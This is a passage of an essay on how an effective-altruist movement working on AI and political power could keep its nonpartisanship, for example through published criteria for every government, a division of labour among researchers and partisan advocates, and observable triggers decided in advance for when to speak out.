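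Wright criticized how the decision was made. He argued that its legal basis was doubtful, that Congress had played no part, and that nobody had published the promises Anthropic made before the government let Fable return. A Republican can agree with all of this and still support the president, and the same objections would apply to a future Democratic president who acted the same way. But Wright's headline accused Trump of a power grab, and many of Trump's supporters would not read past it.

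Judging one act at a time can also miss a pattern. The post on anti-fascism compares authoritarian drift to climbing into a cloud, an image from a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. People can argue about every step, and nobody can say which one took them into the cloud. A group could reduce this problem by keeping a public list of relevant acts and reviewing the whole list once a year.

### Publishing criteria for every government

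The 2020 post proposed a standing panel to decide when the movement should support or oppose a candidate. The panel would consider how well the candidate matched the movement's priorities, how much the result would matter, the possible backlash, and whether there were good ways to help. A forum moderator replied that he would trust such a panel more if it usually recommended doing nothing.

Those criteria are unsuitable for a group that studies the abuse of power, because a party that wanted less foreign aid would score lower under them even if it respected every court ruling. The group would do better to ask whether a government obeys final court orders, lets outside auditors inspect its AI, and discloses what it asks AI suppliers to change. It could then publish the answers for each administration, including the ones its members voted for.

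People still have to apply the criteria, and a panel drawn from this movement would lean heavily one way. In a 2020 poll of a Facebook group for effective altruists interested in politics, one of 82 respondents supported Trump. The panel would need several conservatives who could publish their disagreements. Even then, if one president failed most of the tests, his party would probably call the panel biased. Governments elsewhere have said the same of groups that counted their violations.

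### Dividing the work

Not everyone needs the same policy. *Politics is an EA blindspot* recommends that most people in the movement stay nonpartisan while a few speak openly about politics, without claiming to represent anyone else. It also suggests recruiting committed partisans on both sides, as corporations and the cryptocurrency industry do. The organiser of the democracy event similarly proposed letting the Centre stay cautious and building separate organisations that take more political risks.

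In work on AI and political power, neutral researchers could test systems and publish findings, Republican and Democratic advocates could each take those findings to their own party, and campaigners could work on elections with their own money. Brennan's advice already separates donors from future officials. Campaigners also need less help from large foundations than the other groups do, at least for gifts directly to candidates. An individual can give a federal candidate at most $7,000 per election cycle, so a billionaire who gave the maximum to everyone Brennan recommends would give $64,000, the same as any other donor who did so.

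The shortage of Republicans is a serious weakness in this plan. One forum member suggested that if 80 per cent of the community supported one party, the other 20 per cent should post four times as often to balance the discussion. Another asked what would happen once every subject became partisan. A quota also would not create new conservatives. In the thread on whether American democracy is at risk, a participant said that the movement's main funder had stopped supporting some right-wing and centrist projects. The participant added that nearly everyone they knew of with influence in the new administration had come through Twitter or the rationalist community, from which effective altruists had kept their distance.

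Outsiders may also refuse to see the groups as separate if they share donors and staff. Critics found it easy to describe Public First's Republican and Democratic arms as Anthropic's. Neutral researchers would be more convincing if they published a full list of their donors and none of those donors funded the campaigners. The field has few donors, so this would require some groups to turn down money they need.

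### Deciding in advance when to speak

A group that is unsure can choose now which events would end its silence. The author of the anti-fascism post asks readers to name a specific, observable event, not something like "when democracy is threatened". For a research group, the plan might look like this, with invented examples:

- If a government disobeys a final Supreme Court order for 30 days, the group will name the president in its reports as a leading danger.
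- If officials order a supplier to make government AI obey the president over the law, the group will publish what it knows and stop advising them.
- If a president tries to postpone a national election or serve a third term, the group's leaders will be free to campaign against him through a separate organisation.

Outsiders can check each of these, and they would apply to either party. The third is close to the line the commenter on Thing of Things had already drawn, so a group might find conservatives willing to sign it before they know whom it will affect.

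A probability is a poor trigger for giving up nonpartisanship. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* distinctly possible, a collection of forecasts from October 2025, asks readers what chance of authoritarian capture would justify more effort. A follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, found that the typical market had since moved only 3 percentage points across nine questions, while experts' ratings of American democracy had fallen by 14 on a 100-point scale. It concludes that the markets are wrong, but both could be right, because the markets estimate the chance of a future event and the experts rate the present quality of democracy. A group that relied on a number would not know whether its threshold had been crossed.

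A leader can also do a lot of damage without crossing any line on the group's list, and publishing the list could show him how far he can go. Waiting for a line to be crossed may be too slow. Laura Gamboa's research suggests that opponents achieve most by using courts and elections before a government has captured them, so a group that waits for a president to defy the Supreme Court may warn too late. Including a few early, fairly minor triggers, such as a refusal to let auditors inspect a government AI system, would reduce this danger. The group could respond to those with a public letter and save stronger measures for later.

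People are also poor at keeping such promises. They can always find a reason why an event doesn't count, or react to something that was never on the list. The Toronto author's line was crossed at a first counter-protest, when a police officer hit an elderly woman with the handle of his bicycle. A group could therefore give its list to a few outsiders from both parties, who would say publicly when one of the events had happened. They could also report each year if none had, which might persuade some of the president's supporters that the group was willing to clear him.
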